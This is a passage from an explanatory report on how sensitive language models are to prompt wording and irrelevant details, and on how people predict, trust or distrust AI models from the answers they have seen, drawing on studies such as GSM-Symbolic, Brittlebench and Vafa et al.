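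Wording also affected accuracy on individual questions. Two of the prompts differed only in whether they began "Please answer" or "I order you to answer". One opening raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 61 percentage points over the other on one question, while the reverse was true on a different question, by 63 points. These were the most extreme of 198 questions, but differences this large over 100 runs are too large to be plausibly due to chance. Across the whole set they cancelled out almost completely, so neither opening was better in general, and a user had no way to know which would work better on a particular question.

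Removing an instruction about how to format the answer had a more consistent effect. It reduced the share of questions the models got right every time, by about 9 percentage points for GPT-4o and about 12 for GPT-4o mini, but made little difference to the share they got right most of the time. Without the instruction, the models seem to have been about as able to answer the questions, but less reliable from one attempt to the next.

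### One hundred maths problems turned into 5,000

Changing the numbers in a maths problem changes its answer, but most people would still regard it as the same problem. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question test. In another set of problems, they added a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer.

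They tested 25 models, including these four. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Most models did somewhat worse on the new problems, and changing numbers lowered their scores more than changing names. One possible reason is that the training data included the original problems, which are on the web. Mirzadeh and colleagues went further and suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. Results from changing names and numbers alone are poor evidence for such a broad conclusion, since these changes had practically no effect on GPT-4o.

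### The re-evaluation

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the names-and-numbers test on 20 of the models, all open-weight (anyone can download them). A model that finds one version of a problem hard will probably struggle with the other 49, so their analysis gave each template its own level of difficulty instead of treating the 50 versions as independent tests. Scores changed significantly for only 8 of the 20 models. After a correction for testing 20 models at once, only the fall in the score of Microsoft's phi-2, from 60% to 39.7%, was still significant. According to an appendix in the original paper, that paper's own results would not be significant under a different test that other researchers had proposed.

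With only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points may not be statistically significant. In the re-evaluation, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the new problems, and the average drop across all 20 was about 5 points. Because every model answered the same problems, this agreement is weaker evidence than 20 independent tests would be, where such a result would be very unlikely to be chance. If the new problems were slightly harder, nearly every model would do worse.

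The new problems do seem to have been harder, because they contained larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding up the logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

Each extra digit in a number adds about 1 to γ. A problem containing 4 and 8 scores about 1.5, and one containing 44 and 58 scores about 3.4. When the researchers took γ into account, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. An arithmetic mistake still makes the answer wrong, but it doesn't show that a model has merely memorized the steps. Such mistakes are also unsurprising, since people make more of them with larger numbers too.

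The original prompt included eight solved problems as examples. The researchers also tried rewording the solutions, setting them out under headings, and replacing them with Python code in two styles. Five of the eight models showed no significant drop in accuracy from the original problems to the new ones with any of these four alternatives. Phi-2 was not one of the five, but its drop also disappeared when it wrote code. With the simpler code style, it solved 66.6% of the new problems and 63% of the originals, so its difficulty seems to have been mostly with arithmetic.

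The lack of a drop is less reassuring for one of the five, Llama-3-8B. Rewording the solutions cut its accuracy on the original problems from 55% to 21%, partly because it often gave no answer. That left little room for a further drop. The wording of the examples evidently mattered much more to this model than the numbers in the problems.

The two studies also report different scores on the original problems. Gemma-2-2B scored 46% in the first study and 24% in the second. Długosz and colleagues suggest that the model files may have changed between the studies, or that their prompts may have differed in details as small as a trailing space.

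The re-evaluation covers only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. It leaves out OpenAI's proprietary models and the problems that contain an irrelevant clause, which had caused by far the largest drops.

### Five small kiwis

In one of those problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause helped some but not others.

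Some of the added clauses are less obviously irrelevant. One problem asks how much more the loaves in a purchase cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Both o1 models subtracted the donated items. Some people might do the same, because school problems rarely mention a quantity that doesn't matter, but Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test any people. The o1-preview model made a clearer mistake on a problem that gives today's prices and adds that prices were 10% lower last year. It took 10% off what the shopper should pay now.

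*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compared such misleading clauses with filler of similar length that used the same number in a context irrelevant to the calculation. This filler lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points, about half to two thirds as much as the misleading clauses did. Filler without digits had no measurable effect, so the extra length was not the problem. Much of the drop came from the presence of an irrelevant number, and the rest came from the suggestion that the number mattered.

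Reasoning models are less easily distracted than standard models, but their scores still fall. *DAGGER* (2026) added distracting information to maths problems in Bengali. Standard models lost up to 40.7 points, while reasoning models lost 14 to 20 and wrote about five times as much text. Most of the models it names are small, and Bengali probably makes the task harder for them, so these figures do not carry over to a leading model working in English.

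### More recent models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) made many kinds of changes to well-known benchmarks and checked that the questions still had the same answers. The models tested included two that were among the best in late 2025. The table shows how many percentage points the most harmful change of each kind took off accuracy, on average across six multiple-choice benchmarks.

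| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra characters before or after the prompt | Added persona, emotion or explanation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos and odd spacing lowered every model's performance by a similar amount, so larger models had no clear advantage. Extra characters around the prompt, such as quotation marks or blank lines, seriously hurt the smallest Llama model's performance but had little effect on Claude or GPT-5. Paraphrasing had little effect on any model except GPT-5. The effect may have been small partly because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and its tidy prose could be easier for a model to process than a person's.

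These numbers probably overstate the effect of a typical change, since they use the worst change of each kind. GPT-5 was run with minimal reasoning and might have done better with more. Newer models have replaced both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Romanou and colleagues also estimate that prompt changes account for up to half of the variation in whether a model gets a question right. They ran each prompt only once, so the estimate includes run-to-run variation, and they call it an upper bound. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) describes its measurements as lower bounds, because it used strictly filtered automatic paraphrases that cover only some of the ways users might phrase a question. The true figure for ordinary use could be anywhere between these bounds.

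Rewording doesn't necessarily remove a failure either. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether chatbots let stored memories about a user influence answers where they shouldn't. When it paraphrased 50 of its test cases, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate on one kind of error went from 36% to 34%, while Gemini 3 Pro's went from 68% to 76%, an increase of four cases. On another kind of error, GPT-5.2 failed 52% of the time with either wording. A user who saw these models fail would have been right to expect similar failure rates with other phrasings.

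For AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, inconsistency between runs may be the bigger problem. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and measured the two kinds of variation separately. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

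An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time, as in the top row of the invented example, scores 0.04. The score for wording is accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. Like Hua's averages, this ratio can hide changes on individual tasks, because an agent could fail some tasks it passed with the original wording, pass an equal number it had failed, and still score 1.

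The models' overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of releases. Rabanser and colleagues consider consistency and predictability the most urgent problems, rather than robustness to wording.

Spreads of 76 points come from older models and a scoring method that exaggerates them. In the newer models, a harmless change of wording or a few typos usually moves the average score by 0 to 10 points, which is enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models but far too little to show that either can't reason. The evidence that irrelevant information misleads models is stronger, at least for small models and the leading ones of 2024. But a user can't tell from an average whether a model would give the same answer again to a particular question. Anyone relying on that answer should ask the question several times, in different words, before counting it as part of the model's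 track record.

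## How people predict a model's success from its past answers

People check only some of a model's answers, and from those they judge what else it can handle. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these judgments the human generalization function, and they ran a large survey to measure it. They write it as

b(x | x′, f)

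The function's value is the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing how it answered another question, x′. Suppose someone thinks a model has a 60% chance of getting a question about metabolism right, then lowers their estimate to 45% after seeing it fail a chemistry question. For this pair of questions, the function's value is 0.45 and the change in belief is −0.15. If the model had failed a question about a sitcom instead, they might have stayed at 60%.

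The function measures human task similarity, since people change their predictions most when two questions seem related. Whether their new predictions are correct depends on model task similarity.

### Accuracy on a test and accuracy in use

A benchmark gives every model the same questions, but people give different models different work. Vafa and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of accuracy:

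accuracy on a test = Σ p(x) · t(x)

accuracy in use = Σ h(x | f) · t(x)

t(x) is 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. p(x) is question x's share of the test and is the same for every model. h(x | f) is question x's share of all the questions people give model f, and it depends on what they believe f can do.

One model dominates another if it correctly answers every question the other does. A dominating model can never score lower on a fixed test, but it can do worse in use, as an example from the paper shows. The table adds invented numbers to the example, with ten questions of each kind.

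| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10 right | 10 right |
| Single-variable calculus | 10 wrong, not handed over | 10 wrong, handed over |
| Multivariable calculus | 10 wrong, not handed over | 10 right |
| Accuracy on all 30 questions | 33% | 67% |
| Accuracy on questions handed over | 10 of 10 (100%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |

A user correctly works out that Model 1 can only do arithmetic, and so gives it only arithmetic problems. Model 2 can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Because students learn single-variable calculus before multivariable, the user assumes Model 2 can do all three and gives it every problem. Model 2 is at least as good as Model 1 on each type of problem, but it is less accurate in use because the user also gives it the single-variable problems it can't solve.

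Vafa and colleagues prove that this can happen with almost any pair of models. The only conditions are that the dominating model gets at least one question wrong and the other model gets at least one right. If people ask the better model only a question it fails, and the weaker model only a question it can answer, the better model's accuracy in use is 0% and the weaker one's is 100%. Because the proof puts no limit on how badly people choose questions, it shows that a reversal is possible, but not that it is common.

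Lower accuracy in use also doesn't make a model less useful. Model 2 gave twice as many right answers as Model 1. Count each right answer as a gain of 1 and each error as a loss of α, and assume that a question the user keeps is worth nothing either way:

value of Model 1 = 10

value of Model 2 = 20 − 10α

Model 2 is the better choice as long as α is below 1. It becomes the worse choice only when an error does more harm than a right answer does good. This is normal in medicine or law, but not when someone is brainstorming slogans and can throw away the bad ones.

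Even when errors have serious consequences, the loss comes from the user's mistaken belief. Someone who knew about the gap in Model 2's abilities would get all 20 right. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model in which users see a system's average quality but not how reliable it is on a particular task. In this model, a user who can tell where the system is reliable benefits from it even when using it for everything would do more harm than good.

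Gans also describes how a test average can mislead people who have no false beliefs about particular tasks. He compares a model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, where long spans sag more than short ones. If 2-meter and 8-meter spans alternate, the average span is 5 meters. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 meters. Similarly, if users' tasks are spread evenly, more of them fall into the wide gaps in a model's knowledge than a count of the gaps would suggest.

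### When a better system did lower people's scores

An older experiment tested real people with a simpler kind of AI. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, had online workers sort boxes into defective and not defective with advice from an AI called Marvin. For each box, a worker could accept Marvin's advice, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the answer computed for no gain or loss. An error therefore cost four times what a right answer gained. (With these payoffs, Model 1 in the calculus example would earn 40 cents and Model 2 would lose 80.)

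Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted its advice would break even. To earn money, workers had to learn when it was wrong. They saw the result of each decision, and Marvin's errors followed a simple pattern, such as being wrong on every blue square. After 75 of the 150 boxes, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the update introduced errors on boxes that Marvin had got right before, and these workers scored lower than those whose Marvin was never updated. For others, the update only removed errors, for instance by limiting them to small blue squares, and their scores rose.

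People did better with a model after an update that only removed errors. Such an update produces a dominating model, so this result limits what the dominance proof implies for practice. These workers accurately understood Marvin's weaknesses and had no reason to start trusting it on tasks it would fail. A more capable model is dangerous when its new successes lead people to expect others that don't follow, so its practical effect depends on how people's expectations change.

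### The survey

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments about pairs of questions. The questions came from 79 tasks in MMLU, a benchmark covering school, university and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of puzzles and reasoning problems chosen to be difficult for language models. In a survey that never named a model, each respondent first estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate.

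In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one question usually didn't change people's beliefs about how it would do on the other. This is sensible, since a model's answer about a sitcom reveals little about its arithmetic. But a random survey would mostly have recorded unchanged beliefs, so the researchers ran the survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and then used more pairs of that kind in the next stage. As a result, the full dataset contains more changes of belief than a random sample would.

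Wrong answers changed people's beliefs more often than right answers did. On 10,000 random pairs, the trained BERT model estimated the average probability of a change in belief at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures may be too high because of how the researchers chose the training pairs, but the same difference appears in the survey responses. One respondent wrote, "This question is just math, it should know", and another was put off because the model "had a problem with an easy question".

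BERT could predict fairly well from the text of the two questions whether people's beliefs would change, with an AUC of 0.81. This means that, given one pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT rated the first as more likely to cause a change 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple formula that used only whether the model people were judging had been right or wrong scored 0.60, and one that also used whether both questions came from the same task scored 0.69. People evidently share some fairly regular habits of generalization that go beyond noticing that two questions belong to the same subject.

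The 0.81 score probably overstates how predictable people are in general. The researchers took the 492 test pairs from the two extremes of their own predictions, the 1% most likely to change beliefs and the 1% least likely. Typical pairs fall in between and would be harder to predict. The score also measures only whether people changed their minds, not how much or whether they were right to. GPT-4 scored 0.64 on the same task, but it was given ten examples, while BERT was trained on more than 18,000, so the gap is weak evidence about the merits of small and large models.

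### How well the beliefs matched eight models

The paper's best-known result compares people's estimated beliefs with what eight models could actually do. It rests on a rule for when to hand over a question. If a right answer gains 1 and an error costs α, handing it over pays when the expected gain b exceeds the expected loss α(1 − b), which means when

b > α / (1 + α)

With α = 1 the threshold is 50%. With α = 99, where one error cancels out 99 right answers, it is 99%.

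The researchers then scored each model by how well people's beliefs matched its results:

score = Σ [y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)] ÷ Σ [y + α(1 − y)]

Here y is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score rises with people's confidence in right answers and their doubt about wrong ones, and the doubt counts α times as much. A score of 1 would mean complete confidence in every right answer and none in any wrong one. The table shows five of the eight models.

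| Threshold | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.396 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.390 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.388 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. The best at 99% was Alpaca 7B, a small and much less capable model from Stanford. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them, because a few good answers make people overconfident.

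In one case, respondents who saw Llama-2 70B work out an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do a basic arithmetic problem, which it then got wrong. In another, the model correctly answered a question about players swapping positions in a soccer match but failed a problem with almost identical wording.

### Does the table support the conclusion?

At the 99% threshold, the largest difference among the eight models is only 0.013, between GPT-4 and Alpaca. Each score comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the paper gives no margins of error. If GPT-4 got 150 of the 500 wrong, and beliefs typically varied by 15 percentage points between questions, the average belief about its wrong answers would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, nearly as large as the gap. Every model faced the same questions, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise than this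 estimate suggests, but not enough to settle the order.

A second scoring method gave a similar pattern, with GPT-4 best at 50% and worst at 99%. But GPT-4 was still the best at 95%, where a wrong answer loses 19 times as much as a right answer gains. Any reversal in the ranking therefore occurs only when errors carry a very heavy penalty, and where it begins depends on the scoring formula.

Nobody in the study chose questions to give a model. The beliefs in the table are estimates from the BERT model rather than answers people gave about GPT-4 or Alpaca. At the 99% threshold, a score of about 0.38 means that people would, on average, give the model's wrong answers a little over a 60% chance of being right. That is too high, but someone who insisted on 99% confidence would normally refuse to use a model they rated at 60%. The score uses the average belief and doesn't use the threshold to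 decide which questions the model would get.

Because the survey didn't name the models, a more accurate model's score at a high threshold will tend to fall even if people are not overconfident about it. Respondents didn't know whether they were judging GPT-4 or something far weaker, and the BERT model received only the two questions and whether the earlier answer was right. The estimates for two models can therefore differ only because one got more of the earlier questions right, or got different ones right. A more accurate model gives people more successes to generalize from, which raises their confidence in all its answers, including the wrong ones.

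Suppose people give a model a 65% chance of answering any new question correctly after seeing it get one right, and a 55% chance after seeing it get one wrong, whatever the subject.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Average belief that an answer will be right | 63% | 59% |
| Score at the 50% threshold | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Score at the 99% threshold | 0.38 | 0.41 |
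| Wrong answers if people hand over all 100 questions | 20 | 60 |

People underestimate the strong model by 17 points and overestimate the weak one by 19. Yet the strong model gets the lower score at the 99% threshold, just as GPT-4 did. With α at 99, wrong answers make up 96% of the total weight for the strong model and 99% for the weak one, so the score is close to an average of people's doubt about the wrong answers alone. Dividing by the total weight then removes any credit for having fewer wrong answers, even though someone who gave every question to the weak model would get three times as many errors.

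The scores at 99% therefore don't show that people would have been better off with Alpaca than with GPT-4. They do support the claims that one visible success makes people slightly more confident about questions the model will fail, and that better models have more visible successes. The result at 50% suggests that for everyday work where mistakes do little harm, people's expectations fitted the most capable model best.

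A small side experiment is better evidence that people's habits of prediction work better on other people than on AI. Vafa and colleagues showed respondents answers to chemistry questions and logic puzzles, some from language models and some from people, without saying which were which. Respondents' predictions were more often correct for people's answers, both when they were confident the next answer would be right and when they expected it to be wrong. Since respondents couldn't tell the two sources apart, the difference must come from the answers themselves, which followed a more familiar pattern when people gave them. The experiment covered only two tasks and 15 people's answers, so the result may not hold for other subjects.

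### Later experiments

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey with current models, and the eight models the paper scored all date from 2023. People's expectations may also have changed, since many more people now use AI every day. Vafa and colleagues recommended collecting new judgments over time for this reason. They studied only what people conclude from a single answer, whereas most users see many.

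Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied longer experience with an AI in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They had 240 people use what appeared to be one AI assistant for three tasks, in random order, with ten questions in each. They scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. For each question, participants decided whether to let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer.

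Participants carried their opinion of the AI from one job to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated it at the end of one job, they started the next about 3 points higher, or 4 in a simpler analysis. Part of that could reflect optimistic people giving high ratings throughout. But when the researchers left the earlier ratings out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy in the previous job, which depended on the random order of the jobs, also predicted where people started, so experience with one kind of work did influence expectations of another.

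A real model that does well at one task is often better than average at others, so it is reasonable to expect some carry-over. Biswas and colleagues treat any such expectation as irrational, which is too strict for real models, though their scripted AI had unrelated accuracies by design. It is hard to know how much carry-over to expect because that depends on the model and the two tasks.

Within a job, people revised their beliefs about the AI in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under probability theory, given what they had said they would conclude from a right or wrong answer. People who expected the AI to be right were much more likely to let it answer. Among people with equal confidence in the AI, those who were more confident in their own ability used it less.

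*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly small response to failures when money was at stake. The 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and saw it fail one, three or five times. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the observed success rates had carried over exactly, each use would have been worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 after five, a drop of 20 cents rather than 6. The comparison is rough, because success also depended on the participants' own prompts and some people dislike gambling. Bids did not differ significantly by whether the failures were on simple or complicated diagrams.

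These experiments are consistent with the survey's account that people adjust their beliefs sensibly but loosely. They don't test its claim about capable models, because each used a single simulated system. Fewer studies directly test how well people predict a real model's success. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites one by computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, in which people predicted GPT-4's success only slightly better than chance.

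In the mathematical model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), workers who overestimate an AI's success rate delegate too much to it, which widens the range of situations in which AI lowers the quality of their work. Workers who underestimate the success rate avoid some of that harm but also miss out on gains.

If people generalize badly, teaching them where a model fails may help. Mozannar and colleagues tried this earlier with GPT-3.5, but people's answers didn't become more accurate. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, argue that accuracy was the wrong measure, since someone may correctly predict that the model will fail and still not know the answer. In their own user study, teaching people a model's failure patterns improved their predictions of when it would be wrong, but again didn't improve the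 accuracy of people and AI working together.

People can learn more this way when a model's errors form patterns simple enough to remember. Stringham and colleagues looked for such patterns in 4,900 school maths problems, sorted by the skill each one required. They counted a skill as worth a warning if the model failed at least a third of the problems that required it. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%, so a user who knew about it would still be unprepared for most of the model's errors.

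## How people project human difficulty onto AI

Few users know a model's weak points, so they rely on what they know about other people. Human projection is the assumption that the same things make a task hard, or an error unreasonable, for an AI system as for people. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) named this assumption in *Human Learning about AI* and tested it in three experiments. The survey of belief changes had shown that one answer affects people's predictions about related questions. Under projection, the size of that effect depends on how hard the answered question looks.

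### Why an easy failure counts for so much

Exam boards assume that pupils differ in ability and questions differ in difficulty, and that stronger pupils are more likely to answer correctly, as are pupils given easier questions. Under the usual versions of this assumption, a teacher can learn more about a pupil from some answers than from others. In this invented example, a teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak, then sees one answer.

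| Result | Chance for a strong pupil | Chance for a weak pupil | Chance that this pupil is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes an easy question | 98% | 80% | 55% |
| Fails an easy question | 2% | 20% | 9% |
| Passes a hard question | 60% | 15% | 80% |
| Fails a hard question | 40% | 85% | 32% |

Failing an easy question is strong evidence of low ability because strong pupils almost never do it, and passing a hard one is strong evidence of high ability because weak pupils seldom do. Passing an easy question or failing a hard one changes a teacher's mind less.

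Now suppose the new pupil is a machine whose accuracy doesn't depend on how hard people find a question. A strong machine gets 85% of questions right and a weak one 50%. A failure on any question should then lower the chance that the machine is strong from 50% to 23%. Someone who judged it as a pupil would lower the chance to 9% after a failure on an easy question, which is too harsh, and only to 32% after a failure on a hard one, which is too lenient.

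Dreyfuss and Raux allow for people who project only partly:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

When λ is 1, a person assumes a task is as hard for the machine as it is for people, and when λ is 0, they judge its difficulty for the machine correctly. The formula also describes how a sensible person with poor information would start from the human difficulty and adjust for what they know about the machine. The less reliable that knowledge is, the larger λ should be. For this reason, Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection an error. It misleads people only when a task is harder or easier for the machine than for people.

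### Predicting ChatGPT's answers to school maths

To find such a case, the researchers took 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics, from fourth grade to high school level. They measured human difficulty by the share of adults who got each question wrong in an online test. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 in August 2023, got 82% of the questions right, compared with 67% for the adults. The adults got about 95% of the easiest tenth of the questions right and 21% of the hardest tenth. ChatGPT got roughly 80% right at every level, so its results did not correlate with human difficulty.

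Another 911 people solved ten of the questions each and, for a small bonus, estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered each one correctly. Their estimates fell from around 90% on the easiest questions to 65% on the hardest. Participants overestimated ChatGPT on the easy questions and underestimated it on the hard ones. Solving each question first may have strengthened this effect by drawing their attention to how hard it was.

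A separate group of 222 people estimated whether a randomly chosen person had answered correctly, and their estimates fell from 85% to 30%, about twice as steeply as the estimates for ChatGPT. But among the tenth of this group who were most optimistic about other people, estimates fell at nearly the same rate as they did for ChatGPT. The gentler slope for ChatGPT may therefore just reflect a belief that computers are good at maths, rather than people only partly applying human standards to a machine.

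The researchers then showed participants one of ChatGPT's answers to a very easy or very hard question and let them revise an estimate about a different question. In the paper's regression results, a success on a hard question raised confidence by about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy question lowered it by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Both effects are in the direction projection predicts, but the second was smaller. One explanation Dreyfuss and Raux offer is that the estimate always concerned a hard question, so a failure on an easy one may have seemed less relevant.

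How wrong these beliefs were depends on the model. The researchers also gave the same questions to GPT-4 and to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. GPT-4 got about 95% right, which left little room for difficulty to matter. Bard's success rate fell by about 0.3 percentage points for each extra point of human difficulty. People's estimates for ChatGPT fell by 0.32 points, so applied to Bard they would have been too high overall but would have fallen with difficulty at almost exactly the right rate.

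### Handing over everything or nothing

Someone who projects fully has trouble dividing work between people and AI. If they see the AI beat people at hard problems, they conclude it is more able overall and must also beat people at easy ones. If they see it do worse than people at one kind of problem, they conclude it is worse at everything. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, in their model, such a person never settles on using AI for only one of two kinds of task, even when that would be best.

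One experiment tested this with problems in two colors. People solved 78% of the blue problems, which were mostly from the lower grades, and 23% of the green ones, which were mostly from high school. The AI solved 66% of each. Participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or the AI, and after each choice they saw whether the answer was right. At the end they chose who would do ten more problems of each color.

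Some participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a name, a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others worked with the same AI presented as a "black box", without any human references. Based on earlier research into human-like machines, the researchers assumed that participants would project more onto Morgan.

| Final choice | Morgan | Black box | Expected right answers out of 20 |
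|---|---|---|---|
| People for easy problems, AI for hard ones | 55% | 73% | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% | 13.2 |

These percentages come from a later run of the experiment, with only 59 people in one group and 58 in the other. Before the first run, Raux (2024), in *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*, registered a plan for 300 to 320 participants. He predicted that the black-box group would hand over everything less often and choose the best division more often. In the original sample of 309, only the first prediction came true. Many participants seemed not to have realized which color of problem was harder for people, so the researchers labeled the problems "grade school" and "high school" and repeated the experiment with the smaller groups. The difference in handing over everything is the more reliable result because it appeared both times.

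Removing the name and logo also made people less confident in the AI from the start, which by itself would lead them to give it less work. The difference between the groups remained when the researchers adjusted for those initial beliefs. But the experiment changed only the AI's appearance, so it did not change projection directly.

### Equally useless answers, one of them stranger

The parenting website ParentData.org has a chatbot called Dewey, which matches each question to the closest one in a prepared set and shows that question's answer. Staff have checked all the answers, so Dewey's typical mistake is to give good advice that answers a different question. When asked which car seat to buy, it once explained where in the car to install one, and when asked nearly the same question, reworded, it discussed brands of baby food.

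Both answers are useless to a parent who wants to buy a car seat, but a person could conceivably misunderstand the question in the first way and is much less likely to do so in the second. Dreyfuss and Raux looked for pairs like this in real conversations. One set of parents rated how useful each answer was, and another set estimated the chance that a reasonable human would make the same mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux kept five pairs in which the two answers had the same median usefulness but differed in how reasonable the mistake seemed.

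They then showed 905 parents and prospective parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. About half saw the more reasonable mistakes and half the stranger ones. Confidence in Dewey fell in both groups, but the drop was 80% larger among those who saw the stranger mistakes. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Among those who had seen the more reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen the stranger ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used it.

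Parents in both groups judged the same chatbot, Dewey, and other parents had rated a large majority of its answers as highly useful. Its strange mistakes showed that it measures similarity differently from a person, but not that it was wrong more often. The parents expected a competent adviser's mistakes to resemble the right answer, so they were projecting human similarity, rather than human difficulty, onto the chatbot.

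The answers may not have been equally useless, however. In all five pairs, the stranger answer was rated slightly less useful on average, although with about 26 raters per answer, none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers adjusted for usefulness, the gap in people's willingness to continue remained.

### The cost of distrust

Projecting human difficulty onto AI can cause undertrust as well as overtrust. In the best-known examples, people are impressed by a hard success and then rely on AI for something simple. The parenting experiment shows the opposite reaction, which can be more harmful. In the experiment with Morgan, using the AI for everything would produce 13.2 right answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 for the best division of problems between person and AI and 10.1 for not using the AI at all. A participant who stopped using it after a few failures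 on grade-school problems would have lost its help with the high-school ones, where it was almost three times as accurate as people.

Distrust is also harder to correct than overreliance, because people who stop using an AI no longer see its results, while people who rely on it too much will see some of its failures. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, rejecting AI completely is therefore stable however good the AI is. When the model is extended to an AI that improves over time, people adopt it too late, because it still fails at things they find easy, and then adopt it for everything at once, including tasks that people still do better.

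Strange mistakes may even be less dangerous than plausible ones. A parent who asks about car seats and reads about baby food loses a few seconds. A plausible answer to a slightly different question is harder to notice, as consultants at BCG found when GPT-4 produced a persuasive argument for the wrong brand. If people judge obvious mistakes more harshly, they may end up preferring a system whose errors are harder to catch.

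Not every experiment finds that people penalize AI more for failing at easy tasks than at hard ones. Anthis and colleagues expected a larger penalty for easy failures in their study of diagrams, partly because of Dreyfuss and Raux's results, but average bids were almost the same after failures at simple diagrams (23 cents) as after failures at complicated ones (25 cents). Easy failures did lower participants' general expectations of AI slightly more, so participants may have noticed that these failures were odd without letting that affect their bids.

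The researchers suggest that it matters both whether an AI's abilities match what people expected and how clearly people can see where those abilities end. Nobody distrusts a calculator because, unlike a person, it is superb at arithmetic but cannot hold a conversation. In the diagram study, people could learn that an AI failed at the simple ones about as easily as they could learn that it failed at the complicated ones, whereas Dewey's strange answers followed no pattern a parent could see. This would explain why the two experiments disagree, though no one has yet tested it by making an AI's odd errors more or less predictable.

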